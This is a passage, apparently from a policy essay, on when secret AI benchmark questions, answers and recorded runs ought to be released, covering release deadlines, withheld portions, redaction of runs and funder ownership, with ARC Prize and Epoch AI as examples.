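| Runs on public questions | With the scores | The questions are no longer secret |
| Ordinary secret questions and answers | When the owner retires them, with a latest date set in advance | Outsiders can check for errors, and the test has no more use for secrecy |
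| Runs on secret questions | With the questions | A run usually repeats the question |
| Dangerous questions, answers and runs | No fixed date; vetted experts can read them meanwhile | The information may stay dangerous after the test ends |

The release deadline matters because an owner could otherwise keep a flawed test in use to avoid scrutiny. ARC Prize's yearly versions suggest a workable schedule. An owner that released a new version each January could promise to publish the old one, with its answers and runs, by the following January. Errors would then come to light within about two years. The owner could publish a small random sample sooner, so that outsiders could estimate the error rate while the test was still in use.

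Once retired questions are released, developers may train on them, so researchers can no longer reliably measure progress over several years by running an old test on new models. Withholding perhaps a fifth of each retired test would preserve some of that use. Recorded runs may also contain a developer's confidential instructions or a model's private reasoning. The developer might want to remove this material before release, and should have to mark each cut.

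Whoever pays for a test may also own it, in which case the people who run it cannot promise to release it. Epoch AI, for example, could not have published OpenAI's 300 problems on a set date without OpenAI's consent. The parties should agree on a release date before anyone writes the questions, while contributors can still refuse to take part.
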